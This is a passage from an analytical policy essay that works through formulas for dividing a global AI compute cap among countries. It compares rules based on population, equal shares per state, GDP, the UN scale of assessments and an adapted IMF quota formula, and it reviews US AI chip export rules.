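where *p* is the price per H100e, *Hᵢ* the country's holdings and *a* the world average per person, 0.0024 H100e. A negative result means that the country receives money. At $1,000 per H100e, the United States would pay $13.6 billion a year. India would receive $3.4 billion, Africa $3.7 billion and China $1.4 billion. An H100e that rents for $2 an hour around the clock earns about $17,500 a year, so American owners could afford the charge easily.

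The payments add up to zero, so no outside money is needed. But Rasmussen's scheme relies on the price to discourage emissions and has no cap, so a treaty meant to set a firm limit on compute would have to add one. The voting rule is also risky, because most countries have less compute per person than the average and would gain from a higher price. Rasmussen expects low emitters not to push the price too high, so that the large ones stay in. With compute, that restraint would have to keep a single country in, the United States, which would make 97% of the payments and could end the scheme by leaving.

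If governments traded quotas freely, the per-capita rule would only determine who pays whom, as in Bornstein and Bedi's model of companies, and the American lead would survive. Washington would prefer this to retiring chips, but it would suit Beijing less, because China would receive $1.4 billion a year without moving closer to parity.

Equal shares, whether per person or per country, would not guarantee that ordinary people in poor countries use more AI. They can already use models that run on chips elsewhere, but few do. The World Bank estimates that high-income countries bought 84% of American cloud computing exports in 2023, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries almost none. A government that wanted AI for its hospitals might benefit more from money to rent chips abroad than from the right to own chips.

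### Which people to count, and in which year

Negotiators could argue for counting only adults, on the grounds that small children don't use AI. This would shrink the quotas of countries with young populations. The United Nations estimates that a little under half of all Africans are under 18, compared with about three in ten people worldwide and one in five in China. Counting only adults would cut Africa's quota from 3.8 million H100e to roughly 2.9 million and raise China's from 3.4 million to about 3.9 million. India's would hardly change.

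The treaty must also either fix a population year or update the figures. With updating, the UN's middle projection for 2050 would raise Africa's quota to about 5.1 million H100e and lower China's to 2.6 million. China would therefore prefer a fixed year, although updating would reduce its quota by only about 1% a year. Updating would give countries little incentive to increase their populations, a concern sometimes raised about per-capita climate quotas, because one more child would bring a country at most $73 worth of chips.

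Miscounting is a better reason to be careful with population figures. Nigeria last held a census in 2006. India last held one in 2011 and is due to hold another in early 2027. If India's official population were 1% too high, its quota would be about 29,000 H100e too large, which is small compared with the uncertainty about China's chips. The treaty could use UN estimates instead of national ones, but these also depend on national censuses.

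With equal shares per person, the EU's 450 million people would get 1.09 million H100e whether the EU counted as one party or as 27, but the choice would affect where in Europe that compute could be built. Ireland, with a little over 5 million people, would get about 13,000 H100e, which one 13-megawatt data centre would use up. It already has so many data centres that, as the World Bank notes, it temporarily paused new ones to protect the grid. As a single party, the EU could let Ireland use quota that Romania or Bulgaria didn't need. It did something similar under the Kyoto Protocol, when its 15 members took on a joint emissions cut of 8% and divided it among themselves. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 21%, which left room for Portugal to raise its own by 27%.

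### Per-person tests in treaties

Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main ozone-depleting substances could delay its cuts by ten years. The baseline for those cuts was its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. The per-person figure therefore capped a quota based on existing use.

The result of the same test for compute would depend on the threshold. If the threshold were the world average of 2,430 H100e per million people, China, with 1,400, would pass and the Gulf states would fail. If it were 1,000, China would also fail and have to cut on the same schedule as the United States. Negotiators would surely choose the number with China in mind.

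India has argued since the early 1990s that rights to emit greenhouse gases should follow population. No climate treaty has adopted the idea. The Kyoto Protocol started from past emissions, and the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. In 2007 the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, offered a weaker version, promising that India's emissions per person would never exceed those of developed countries. Such a promise restrains nobody while the rich countries stay far ahead. India would need 61 million H100e, three times the entire cap, to match the American level of compute per person. The per-capita formula goes much further, because it would immediately bring the United States down to the average.

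### The same quota for every state

A treaty could treat states as equals instead of people. With *n* parties, the formula is

quota of each country = C / *n*

If all 193 members of the United Nations signed, each would get about 104,000 H100e. Tuvalu, with some 10,000 inhabitants, would get as much as India, compared with about two dozen H100e under the per-capita rule. The United States would retire more than 99% of its chips. The 54 African countries would together receive 5.6 million H100e, almost all of which would go unused. The fill rate is at most 17%, and the true figure is lower because the example groups large hosts such as Malaysia under "rest of the world".

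With equal shares per country, the EU would get 2.8 million H100e if the treaty counted it as 27 states, but about 120,000 if it counted it as one party. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, might get no quota because it isn't a UN member.

Equal limits suit a treaty between two powers better. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and their arsenals were already similar in size. The United States, however, has far more compute than China. If the two countries capped their combined compute at the present 16.4 million H100e and split it equally, each could have 8.2 million. The United States would have to retire 6.2 million, and China could add 6.2 million. The fill rate would be 62% before China added any.

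### The American ceilings of January 2025

The United States has written equal national limits on AI chips into law. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the "AI Diffusion Rule". It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and set different rules for three groups of countries, which analysts call tiers.

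- Tier 1 consisted of 18 close partners of the United States, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they had certified that they met certain conditions.
- Tier 2 was everybody else, about 150 countries. Each could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 to the end of 2027. That is about 49,900 H100e. BIS would normally approve licences up to this ceiling and refuse them afterwards.
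- Tier 3 was China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau. BIS would normally refuse every application.

The ceiling covered only chips subject to American export law and counted them only from January 2025. Failed, resold or relocated chips stopped counting, so a country could replace them. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its ceiling doubled.

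There were also two ways around the national ceiling. Any buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100e a year without a licence. A company that passed an American security review became a "validated end user" with its own allocation in each country, rising from about 40,000 H100e in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. These allocations did not count towards the ceiling, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Three validated companies could together have installed nearly a million H100e by 2027 in a country whose ceiling was 50,000.

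BIS wanted each country to have enough compute to develop models short of the most advanced ones, while limiting the number of chips that could leak to China and giving companies a reason to seek validation. It did not base the ceiling on population or output. A single number was enough for that purpose, but it makes little sense as a way to share out compute. The ceiling works out at 34 H100e per million people in India and about five per person in Tuvalu. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland ended up in the same group as Yemen.

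The rule also split the EU. Ten member states were in Tier 1, and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, each had a ceiling. A Polish company that reached the ceiling could have rented chips in Germany, so in practice the rule would have moved data centres west.

According to CSIS, Malaysia lost the most. Its data centres had a capacity of 100 megawatts in 2023 and were forecast to reach about 3,500 megawatts in 2027, nearly half of it suited to the newest Nvidia hardware. Under a ceiling of 50,000 H100e, the chips would use about 50 megawatts. Parts of the Middle East and Central Asia gained, because buyers there had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip and the rule gave them a predictable allowance.

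CSIS also warns that countries would resent a rule that forbade them even to try to reach the frontier, and might gradually build AI industries that did not depend on American technology. The rule never took practical effect, so this warning was not tested. A treaty would face a milder form of this problem because its members would have agreed to their limits, though India would be unlikely to agree to the same limit as Tuvalu.

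### Why a fixed ceiling shrinks

Because BIS set the ceiling in TPP, a country could buy fewer chips with each new generation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832, a B200 at about 36,000 and a B300 at about 54,000. At those ratings, the ceiling would have covered 49,900 H100s, 21,900 B200s or 14,600 B300s. CSIS gives similar numbers and estimates that by 2027 a country could have bought only about 6,400 of that year's chips.

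Under what CSIS calls a shrinking cap, the countries would have had the same number of operations per second throughout, but a falling share of the world total. On the estimates used in the example, 50,000 H100e was about 0.8% of the world's compute at the end of 2024 and will be about 0.1% at the end of 2026. This decline matters less for a country that wants to run a translation service than for one that wants to compete with the leading labs, because better algorithms will let the translation service do more with the same chips.

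BIS raised the allocations of validated companies every quarter until the start of 2027, and could have done the same for countries. A ceiling set as a number of chips would have the opposite problem, because a country could replace 50,000 H100s with 50,000 B300s and more than triple its compute without exceeding its limit. Under the formula C / *n*, the quota is a share of the cap, so it keeps pace with world compute as long as the parties raise the cap.

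### From national ceilings to conditions on large orders

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule formally remained in place for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office whether the announcement counted as a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office decided that the promise not to enforce did count, but that the planned rescission was not yet final.

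In March 2026 Reuters reported that a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule would drop national ceilings and set conditions on each order according to its size (*US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, Indian Express). The table compares the draft with the rule's Tier 2 requirements.

| Size of order | Diffusion Rule, Tier 2 countries | Draft of March 2026, Tier 1 allies included |
|---|---|---|
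| Up to about 1,000 chips | No licence for up to 1,700 H100e per buyer each year | Licence, unless the seller monitors the chips and software prevents the buyer from linking them into a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Licence, until the country reaches 50,000 H100e (100,000 with government assurances) | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Validated companies only | Possible visits by American export officials as well |
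| 200,000 or more | Validated companies only, up to 320,000 H100e each by 2027 | Investment in American AI data centres or security guarantees |

Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the draft's thresholds in Nvidia GB300 chips, each worth about 3.4 H100e by TPP. If that unit is correct, the top tier would begin at roughly 680,000 H100e, almost 14 times the old national ceiling.

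Under the draft, a country could have bought as much compute as it could afford and Washington would approve. The conditions would also have applied to allies that the Diffusion Rule had exempted. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that such broad licensing suggested the administration wanted leverage in negotiations with allies more than security. The Commerce Department said it would not return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", and cited its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as the model.

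Other countries might face terms like those in the Emirati deal. According to Tom's Hardware, recent licences required the United Arab Emirates to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. If India filled its per-capita quota on the same terms, it would pay up to $100 billion for 3.4 million H100e and have to invest at least as much again in the United States. A rich oil exporter with 11 million people can easily afford that condition, but most of the countries that gain from a per-capita rule could not afford to fill their quotas under it.

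BIS withdrew a draft rule on AI exports from White House review on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). This was probably the draft Reuters had seen, though that isn't clear from the notice. The rule BIS finally published in November 2026 formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. In it, BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, 2026).

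The November rule sets no national totals. It restricts how much compute data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies, and it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American company in Malaysia can import without one.

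## Quotas in proportion to GDP

Europe and Japan would do better under a GDP rule than if quotas followed holdings or population. Let *Yᵢ* be a country's GDP, Y the GDP of all the parties together and C the cap. Then

quota of country *i* = (*Yᵢ* / Y) × C

With a cap of 20 million H100e and a world GDP of $117 trillion, a country may hold one H100e for every $5.9 million of its annual GDP.

To add up GDPs, negotiators have to choose between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in price levels. Rents, haircuts and hospital care are cheap in India, so its GDP is $4.1 trillion at market rates but $17.7 trillion at PPP.

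The table applies the formula both ways, in millions of H100e. The quotas are arithmetic on the example's inputs, and nobody has proposed them.

| Party | Holdings | Quota at market rates | Change | Quota at PPP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 | 5.22 | −9.18 | 2.96 | −11.44 |
| China | 2.0 | 3.31 | +1.31 | 3.96 | +1.96 |
| European Union | 0.8 | 3.60 | +2.80 | 2.84 | +2.04 |
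| United Kingdom | 0.2 | 0.68 | +0.48 | 0.43 | +0.23 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 0.73 | +0.33 | 0.66 | +0.26 |
| India | 0.2 | 0.70 | +0.50 | 1.71 | +1.51 |
| Gulf states | 0.4 | 0.41 | +0.01 | 0.44 | +0.04 |
| Africa | 0.02 | 0.51 | +0.49 | 1.06 | +1.04 |
| Rest of the world | 1.58 | 4.83 | +3.25 | 5.93 | +4.35 |

At market rates the United States gets the largest quota, followed by the EU and then China. At PPP China gets the largest, followed by the United States, with the EU just behind. Switching from market rates to PPP cuts the US quota by 2.3 million H100e and the EU's by almost 0.8 million, and raises India's by a million.

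If quotas were proportional to GDP at market exchange rates, the EU could hold 4.5 times as much compute as it does now, Britain more than three times and Japan nearly twice. Quotas in proportion to population would cut Japan and Britain below their present holdings. Under the GDP rule, Africa could hold more than 25 times as much as now and India 3.5 times, but both would get far more under the population rule. China would get 3.4 million H100e by population, so it has little reason to prefer that rule to GDP at market rates. It would do best if GDP were measured at purchasing power parity (PPP).

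Only the United States would have to retire chips. It would keep 36% of its 14.4 million chips if GDP is measured at market rates and 21% at PPP. The fill rate would be 54% at market rates and 43% at PPP, compared with 30% under equal shares per person. Halving the cap to 10 million would raise the market-rate fill rate to 76%. For the United States to keep all its chips, the cap would have to be 55 million at market rates, a total the world will probably pass in early 2027, or about 97 million at PPP.

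These fill rates are again too high because the table groups countries together. For example, Malaysia's GDP, less than half a trillion dollars at market exchange rates, would give it a quota of about 80,000 H100e, far less than its data centres in Johor already hold.

### Market rates or purchasing power

GDP at market rates is a better measure than GDP at PPP of how many chips a country can buy, because chips cost about the same everywhere. At $30,000 each, 20 million H100e would cost $600 billion, or 0.5% of world output. Under the market-rate formula, any country starting with no chips could fill its quota for 0.5% of one year's GDP. PPP gives poorer countries larger quotas but doesn't make the chips cheaper, so filling a quota from zero would cost about 1.25% of GDP for India and 1.1% for Africa, compared with 0.3% for the United States.

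The drawback of market exchange rates is that they move for reasons unrelated to AI. If the yuan rose 10% against the dollar and nothing else changed, China's quota would grow by 270,000 H100e and overtake the EU's. China manages its exchange rate, so it could do this deliberately, though a stronger currency would hurt its exporters.

GDP rankings can change quickly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts Japan's GDP at $4.34 trillion in 2026, the fourth largest in the world, but expects Britain and India to pass it in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026). A weak yen is part of the reason. An earlier IMF forecast had India passing Japan in 2025, which didn't happen. As Financial Express' *India to overtake Japan as 4th-largest economy in 2027* points out, Japan can fall in the ranking without its economy shrinking.

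India's own quota would meanwhile have fallen from 700,000 to about 635,000 H100e, in a year when its real output grew by roughly 7%. Its GDP was $4.1 trillion for 2025 in the IMF's October 2025 figures and is $4.06 trillion for 2026 in the new ones, while world output has risen to about $128 trillion. A weaker rupee and a lower estimate of India's past output probably explain most of the quota's fall. With the 2026 figures in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), the American quota would fall only from 5.2 to 5.1 million H100e and the Chinese quota would rise only from 3.3 to 3.4 million.

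PPP figures are steadier from year to year, but they rest on international price surveys conducted only every few years, and a new survey can change them abruptly. In 2007 one survey cut the estimate of China's PPP output by about 40%. A revision of that size today would cut China's quota by 1.4 million H100e. Ordinary revisions are much smaller. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6% of world output at PPP in 2025, the United States 14.6% and India 8.2%. With these shares, India would lose about 70,000 H100e compared with the example, and China and the United States would lose about 40,000 each.

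Negotiators could also average the two measures, as the IMF's own quota formula does.

### What GDP stands for

GDP could serve as a measure of how much compute a country can afford and use. If it were a good measure, countries with similar GDPs would hold similar amounts, since only export controls on some buyers have stopped countries from building. Per billion dollars of GDP at market rates, the United States holds 470 H100e, China about 100 and the EU 38. The EU therefore has about a twelfth as much compute per dollar of GDP as the United States and less than half as much as China, though China faces export controls and the EU mostly doesn't. The Gulf states hold 167, close to the world average of 171, so the formula leaves their holdings almost unchanged. At PPP the American figure stays the same, but China's falls to 49 and the EU's to 27.

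Lack of money is not the main cause of Europe's shortage. Filling its market-rate quota would take 2.8 million more H100e and cost up to $84 billion, or 0.4% of the EU's GDP. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres this year, about 2% of American GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The study attributes Europe's shortage to slow permits and grid connections. In its financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre, a one-year delay costs an American owner about $550 million, which is more than the owner would lose if the electricity price doubled. A project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. Germany is the slowest of the ten countries compared.

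Much of Europe's extra quota would go unused for years, because filling it would take around 28 data centres of the size in the Carnegie model. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips by December. The European Commission collected 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building "AI Gigafactories" that same June, but nobody had begun construction a year after the programme was announced. Italy would be entitled to about 435,000 H100e with GDP measured at market exchange rates, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues know of no major AI cluster operating there.

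The other reading is that GDP measures need. A larger economy has more firms, hospitals and offices that would come to depend on AI, so it should have more compute. PPP suits this reading better than market rates, because an Indian hospital that treats as many patients as an American one has about as much work for AI to do, even if it charges a tenth as much. But population also measures need, possibly better than GDP does for services such as medicine and schooling. GDP also counts both oil and legal advice by their price, though AI models can do much more of a lawyer's work than of the work of producing oil.

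Countries can also meet their need for compute with chips located abroad. Many of the chips in Virginia serve foreign customers, so America's 470 H100e per billion dollars of GDP overstates what its own economy uses. A French bank can already rent the same model as an American one. A larger French quota would matter to the bank if Washington cut off access, or if a cap made compute so scarce that American companies served their home customers first. Security of supply is probably Europe's strongest argument for a GDP rule.

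### If compute raises output

Under a GDP rule, a country could get a larger quota by using its compute to grow its economy. If the treaty updates GDP every year, a country with a lot of compute might pull further ahead with each update. Fixing GDP at one date would prevent this, but the shares would then stay the same even as economies changed. A treaty signed in 2005 with fixed weights at market exchange rates would have given Japan twice China's quota, though China's economy is now about 4.5 times as large as Japan's.

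How far an updated rule would run depends on how strongly output responds to compute. Suppose that multiplying a country's compute by some number multiplies its output by that number to the power *a*, and that every country fills its quota. Country A has better schools and roads than country B, which would make its economy 10% larger if the two had equal compute. The larger GDP brings A 10% more quota. The extra compute raises its output further, by a factor of 1.1^*a*, which brings more quota, and so on. Because 1 + *a* + *a*² + … adds up to 1 / (1 − *a*), A's output ends up larger than B's by a factor of

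1.1^(1 / (1 − *a*))

With *a* = 0.1, the 10% lead becomes 11%, and with *a* = 0.5 it becomes 21%. As *a* approaches 1, the lead grows without limit.

Today *a* is probably very small. In the textbook model of competitive markets, it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of the input, in this case compute. Renting out 20 million H100e around the clock at $2 an hour each would earn $350 billion a year, 0.3% of world output, which implies an *a* of about 0.003. *a* could become much larger if AI systems widely replaced workers, because wages make up about half of world income.

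The 2026 growth figures don't show a runaway either. The IMF expects American output to grow 2.3%, with help from AI investment, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026*. World output is growing faster, so the American share at PPP is shrinking even though the United States hosts 72% of the compute. After one year at these rates, the United States would lose about 23,000 H100e of quota and the EU 47,000, while China would gain 54,000 and India 71,000.

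The IMF expects the gap to widen between countries that benefit from AI and those that don't. Just 32 countries account for 95% of global growth, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Deniz Igan of the IMF's research department expects AI investment to drive economies further apart, 凤凰网 reports. If the American economy somehow outgrew the rest of the world by 10% a year for ten years, its share of world GDP at market exchange rates would rise from 26% to 48%.

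But that would take a decade of building without limits. If the cap took effect at once, the United States would lose almost two-thirds of its chips, and any effect of compute on output would then work against it. The feedback helps today's leaders mainly if the treaty starts late, phases in slowly or sets quotas from the GDP of a future year. Basing quotas on average GDP over several past years, and updating them at fixed intervals, would be a reasonable compromise between updating them every year and never updating them.

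### How GDP can be revised or misreported

A government that wants a bigger quota can raise its GDP only slowly, unless it falsifies the figures. If China bought a million H100e before the baseline date under the holdings rule, its quota would rise by 860,000. Under the GDP rule, the same chips would count only through the output they added. Rented out at $2 an hour, they would add at most $17.5 billion a year, which would raise China's quota by about 2,500 H100e. For China to gain 860,000, its economy would have to grow by a third relative to the rest of the world's, which would take more than 15 years at 2026 growth rates. The compute sold each quarter, by contrast, grows about 2.5-fold a year.

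Statisticians can change a country's GDP figure much faster. When Nigeria moved the base year of its national accounts from 2010 to 2019, it began to count digital businesses, small refineries and more of its informal economy, and its measured GDP for 2019 rose by 40.8%. If the revision carried through to 2025, it would add about 60,000 H100e to Nigeria's quota based on GDP at PPP. The IMF considered the revision a proper improvement in the data. But if quotas depended on GDP, finance ministries would have a reason to speed up revisions that raised the figure and delay those that lowered it.

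GDP also includes activity that has little to do with a country's own residents. Ireland initially reported GDP growth of 26% for 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there. Its GDP of about $700 billion would entitle it to 120,000 H100e, compared with 13,000 under equal shares per person. A quota based on gross national income (GNI), which leaves out profits that belong to foreign owners, would give Ireland less.

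For some countries, GDP figures are missing or largely guesswork. The IMF publishes none for Syria after 2010 or Eritrea after 2019, and it doesn't cover Cuba or North Korea, which aren't members. For Venezuela it relies mostly on its staff's own estimates, and it last held a regular consultation with the government in 2004. A treaty would need to give someone the authority to fill these gaps. Outsiders can check a government's claims against electricity use, trading partners' records and satellite images of lights at night, but none of these is precise enough to expose a 2% exaggeration.

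### The United Nations scale of assessments

The United Nations already divides its budget among its members by a formula based on national income, the scale of assessments, which the General Assembly renews every three years. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), which covers 2025 to 2027, starts from each country's gross national income, averaged over base periods of three and six years, and adjusts it for foreign debt. It converts currencies at market rates unless those rates would badly distort a country's income. According to the United Nations, the experts who prepared the scale made exceptions for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela.

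The scale then discounts the income of poorer countries. If a country's income per person is below the world average, the formula leaves out a share of its income equal to 80% of the percentage gap. A country at half the average has a gap of 50%, so the formula leaves out 40% of its income. Countries above the average make up the difference. Finally, no member pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.

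The table shows what would happen if negotiators used these percentages unchanged as quota shares. Each country group's rate is the sum of its members' rates.

| Party | Share of world GDP at market rates | UN rate, 2025–2027 | Quota at the UN rate (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.1% | 22.0% | 4.40 |
| China | 16.6% | 20.0% | 4.00 |
| European Union | 18.0% | 22.2% | 4.44 |
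| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 4.0% | 0.80 |
| Japan | 3.7% | 6.9% | 1.39 |
| India | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.22 |
| Gulf states | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.48 |
| Africa | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.22 |
| Rest of the world | 24.1% | 20.2% | 4.05 |

Japan's rate is nearly double its share of output, partly because the base period, 2017 to 2022, includes years when the yen was much stronger. The fill rate would be 50%.

The UN scale is meant for dividing costs, so if it were used to divide compute quotas, the discount that spares India and Africa a large bill would take away most of their compute. Bangladesh, one of the least developed countries, would get 2,000 H100e instead of the 80,000 it would get in proportion to its GDP. The 22% ceiling, which limits the United States' bill, would reduce its quota by 800,000 H100e. The floor, which requires a small payment from Tuvalu, would give it a quota of 200 H100e.

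A treaty could turn the discount into a bonus by increasing each poorer country's GDP by 80% of the percentage gap between its income per person and the world average. In the example, India's output would count as $6.7 trillion instead of $4.1 trillion, and its quota would be about 1.05 million H100e. Africa's quota would be about 790,000, and the American quota would fall to 4.75 million. The fill rate would be 52%, only two percentage points lower than under the plain market-rate formula.

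The long base periods make the scale slow to respond, but a country's rate can still jump at a renewal. China's rose from 15.3% in 2022–2024 to 20.0%, which would add 950,000 H100e to its quota under the 20-million cap. The General Assembly also reserves the decision for itself rather than leaving it to the technical rules alone. In December 2024, Russia unexpectedly asked for a recorded vote in the Assembly's budget committee. The scale passed by 151 votes to 5, with Togo abstaining, according to the United Nations.

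Quotas based on GDP would give governments a reason to overstate their income. The treaty could require members to use the same national accounts they submit for their UN dues, which rise with reported income, but this would be a weak deterrent. If China overstated its income by 1%, its quota would grow by about 28,000 H100e, worth up to $830 million, while its contribution to the UN's roughly $3.5 billion regular budget would rise by about $6 million a year.

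## The IMF quota formula as a template

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Each of its 191 members has a quota, guided by a formula that combines four economic variables. A compute treaty whose members could not agree on a single criterion might copy this approach. The IMF's history also gives an idea of how much a formula can settle, because countries have argued over quotas since before the Fund existed.

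### What an IMF quota does

A member's quota sets how much money it must pay in, and is stated in special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's unit of account. According to Beijing Review (2010), a country that joins pays up to 25% of its quota in SDRs or a widely accepted currency, such as the dollar or the euro, and the rest in its own currency. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow and sets its share of any new SDRs the Fund issues.

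A member's quota largely decides how many votes it has. The Fund divides 5.502% of all votes equally among its members, according to an IMF table (2010), and the rest in proportion to quotas. The United States therefore has 17.4% of the quotas but 16.5% of the votes. Major decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone, as GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026) points out, and no other member has enough votes to do so.

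### The formula, with China as an example

The present formula dates from 2008. The IMF gives GDP a weight of 50%, openness 30%, variability 15% and reserves 5%, with each variable measured as the member's share of the world total:

combined share = 0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves

GDP is itself a blend, weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at PPP. Openness is the sum of the money that flows into and out of a country for trade, investment income and transfers. Variability measures how far a country's foreign receipts and net capital flows deviate from their trend. Reserves are the foreign currency, gold and SDRs that a country's government or central bank holds.

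The second step applies a compression factor, which is an exponent of 0.95:

calculated share = (combined share)^0.95 / (sum of all members' combined shares, each raised to the power 0.95)

An exponent below 1 shrinks large shares relative to small ones, and the division makes the results add up to 100% again.

China's share of world GDP in the example is 16.6% at market rates and 19.8% at PPP, which blend to 17.9%. Rough estimates of its other shares are 10% for openness, 10% for variability and 25% for reserves. The first step gives

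0.50 × 17.9 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 25 = 14.7%

Raising 0.147 to the power 0.95 gives 0.162. Dividing that by the sum for all members, roughly 1.18, gives China a calculated share of a little under 14%. These inputs are not the Fund's own data, but an error of five percentage points in the weakest of them, the estimate for variability, would change China's share by only about 0.7 points.

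China's actual share is 6.4%, less than half of that.

With a divisor of 1.18, the exponent raises the share of every member whose combined share is below about 3.7%. A combined share of 1% rises by about 7%, to 1.07%, and one of 0.001% rises by about half, to 0.0015%, so the smallest members gain almost nothing in absolute terms.

### What could replace each variable

The variables reflect what an IMF quota is used for. GDP and reserves indicate how much a member can contribute, variability indicates how likely it is to need a loan, and openness indicates how much it has at stake in the world's payments system. A compute quota doesn't involve loans or payments, so reserves, variability and openness each need a substitute.

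| IMF variable | Weight | Stands for | Counterpart for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 50% | Economic weight, ability to contribute | GDP, with the same blend |
| Openness | 30% | Stake in world trade and payments | Compute located in the country |
| Variability | 15% | Likely need to borrow | Population, as a rough measure of need |
| Reserves | 5% | Ability to lend to the Fund | Electricity generation, as the ability to run chips |

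The best match for openness would be the amount of computing a country does for foreigners or buys from them, but nobody publishes that figure for each country. The Fund faced a similar problem when it considered adding a measure of financial openness. An IMF staff paper concluded that data gaps and conceptual problems made such a measure hard to include.

Compute located in a country is easier to measure, but using it would repeat a known fault of the IMF formula's openness variable. Openness counts gross flows, so a part that crosses a border twice on its way to a finished car counts twice, which favours trading hubs. Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента* (2026), a Bulgarian commentary hostile to the present system, complains that small European countries benefit. Similarly, Malaysia would earn quota for the chips in Johor that mostly serve Chinese companies.

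Variability is the weakest part of the IMF formula. In the *Quota Formula Review*, begun in 2011, IMF staff tested it against members' need for Fund resources, and by 2015 they were leaving it out of every formula they simulated. Population is a cruder measure of need, but countries can't change it quickly. Electricity generation favours China, which produces about a third of the world's power. The United States produces about 14%, the EU 9%, India 7%, Britain 1%, and Japan, Africa and the Gulf states about 3% each. Electricity generation has a weight of only 5%, so errors in these rounded 2024 figures hardly matter.

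### The example's quotas under the adapted formula

For the United States, the first step gives

0.50 × 21.6 + 0.30 × 72 + 0.15 × 4.2 + 0.05 × 14 = 33.7%

Almost two-thirds of this comes from the chips it already has. The table shows every party's quota in millions of H100e at a cap of 20 million, for three compression exponents, where 1 means no compression. The quotas are calculated from the example's inputs, and nobody has proposed them.

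| Party | Holdings | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.95 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 | 6.74 | 6.08 | 1.36 |
| China | 2.0 | 3.23 | 3.03 | 0.94 |
| European Union | 0.8 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 0.77 |
| United Kingdom | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| India | 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Gulf states | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Africa | 0.02 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 3.80 |
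| Rest of the world | 1.58 | 4.38 | 5.08 | 11.04 |
| Fill rate | | 62% | 58% | 29% |

The exponent must be applied to each country separately, so the last two columns split the Gulf states, Africa and the rest of the world into 6, 54 and 101 equal-sized countries, respectively. This somewhat overstates these groups' gains. The EU is still treated as one party.

With the Fund's exponent, the United States would retire 8.3 million H100e and keep twice as much compute as China. The fill rate would be slightly higher than the 54% under GDP at market rates. Countries would gain less from stockpiling than under a pure holdings rule, because holdings carry only 30% of the weight. Before compression, one extra H100e would add 0.27 to China's quota instead of 0.90.

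An exponent of 0.95 would move about 660,000 H100e away from the United States, mostly to the rest of the world, but it would do little for the smallest states. Tuvalu's quota would rise from about 9 H100e to about 15. Equal basic shares, modelled on the Fund's basic votes, would help them far more. If the treaty divided 5.502% of the cap equally among 193 states, each would get about 5,700 H100e.

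At 0.5, the exponent affects quotas more than the four variables do. The United States would keep less than a tenth of its chips, and Africa's quota would be more than three times as large as at 0.95. As the exponent approaches zero, every country's quota approaches the same number, C / *n*, so the exponent determines how far a treaty treats states as equals. An option paper from the G20, the group of large economies, instead lists raising the IMF formula's exponent to 1.

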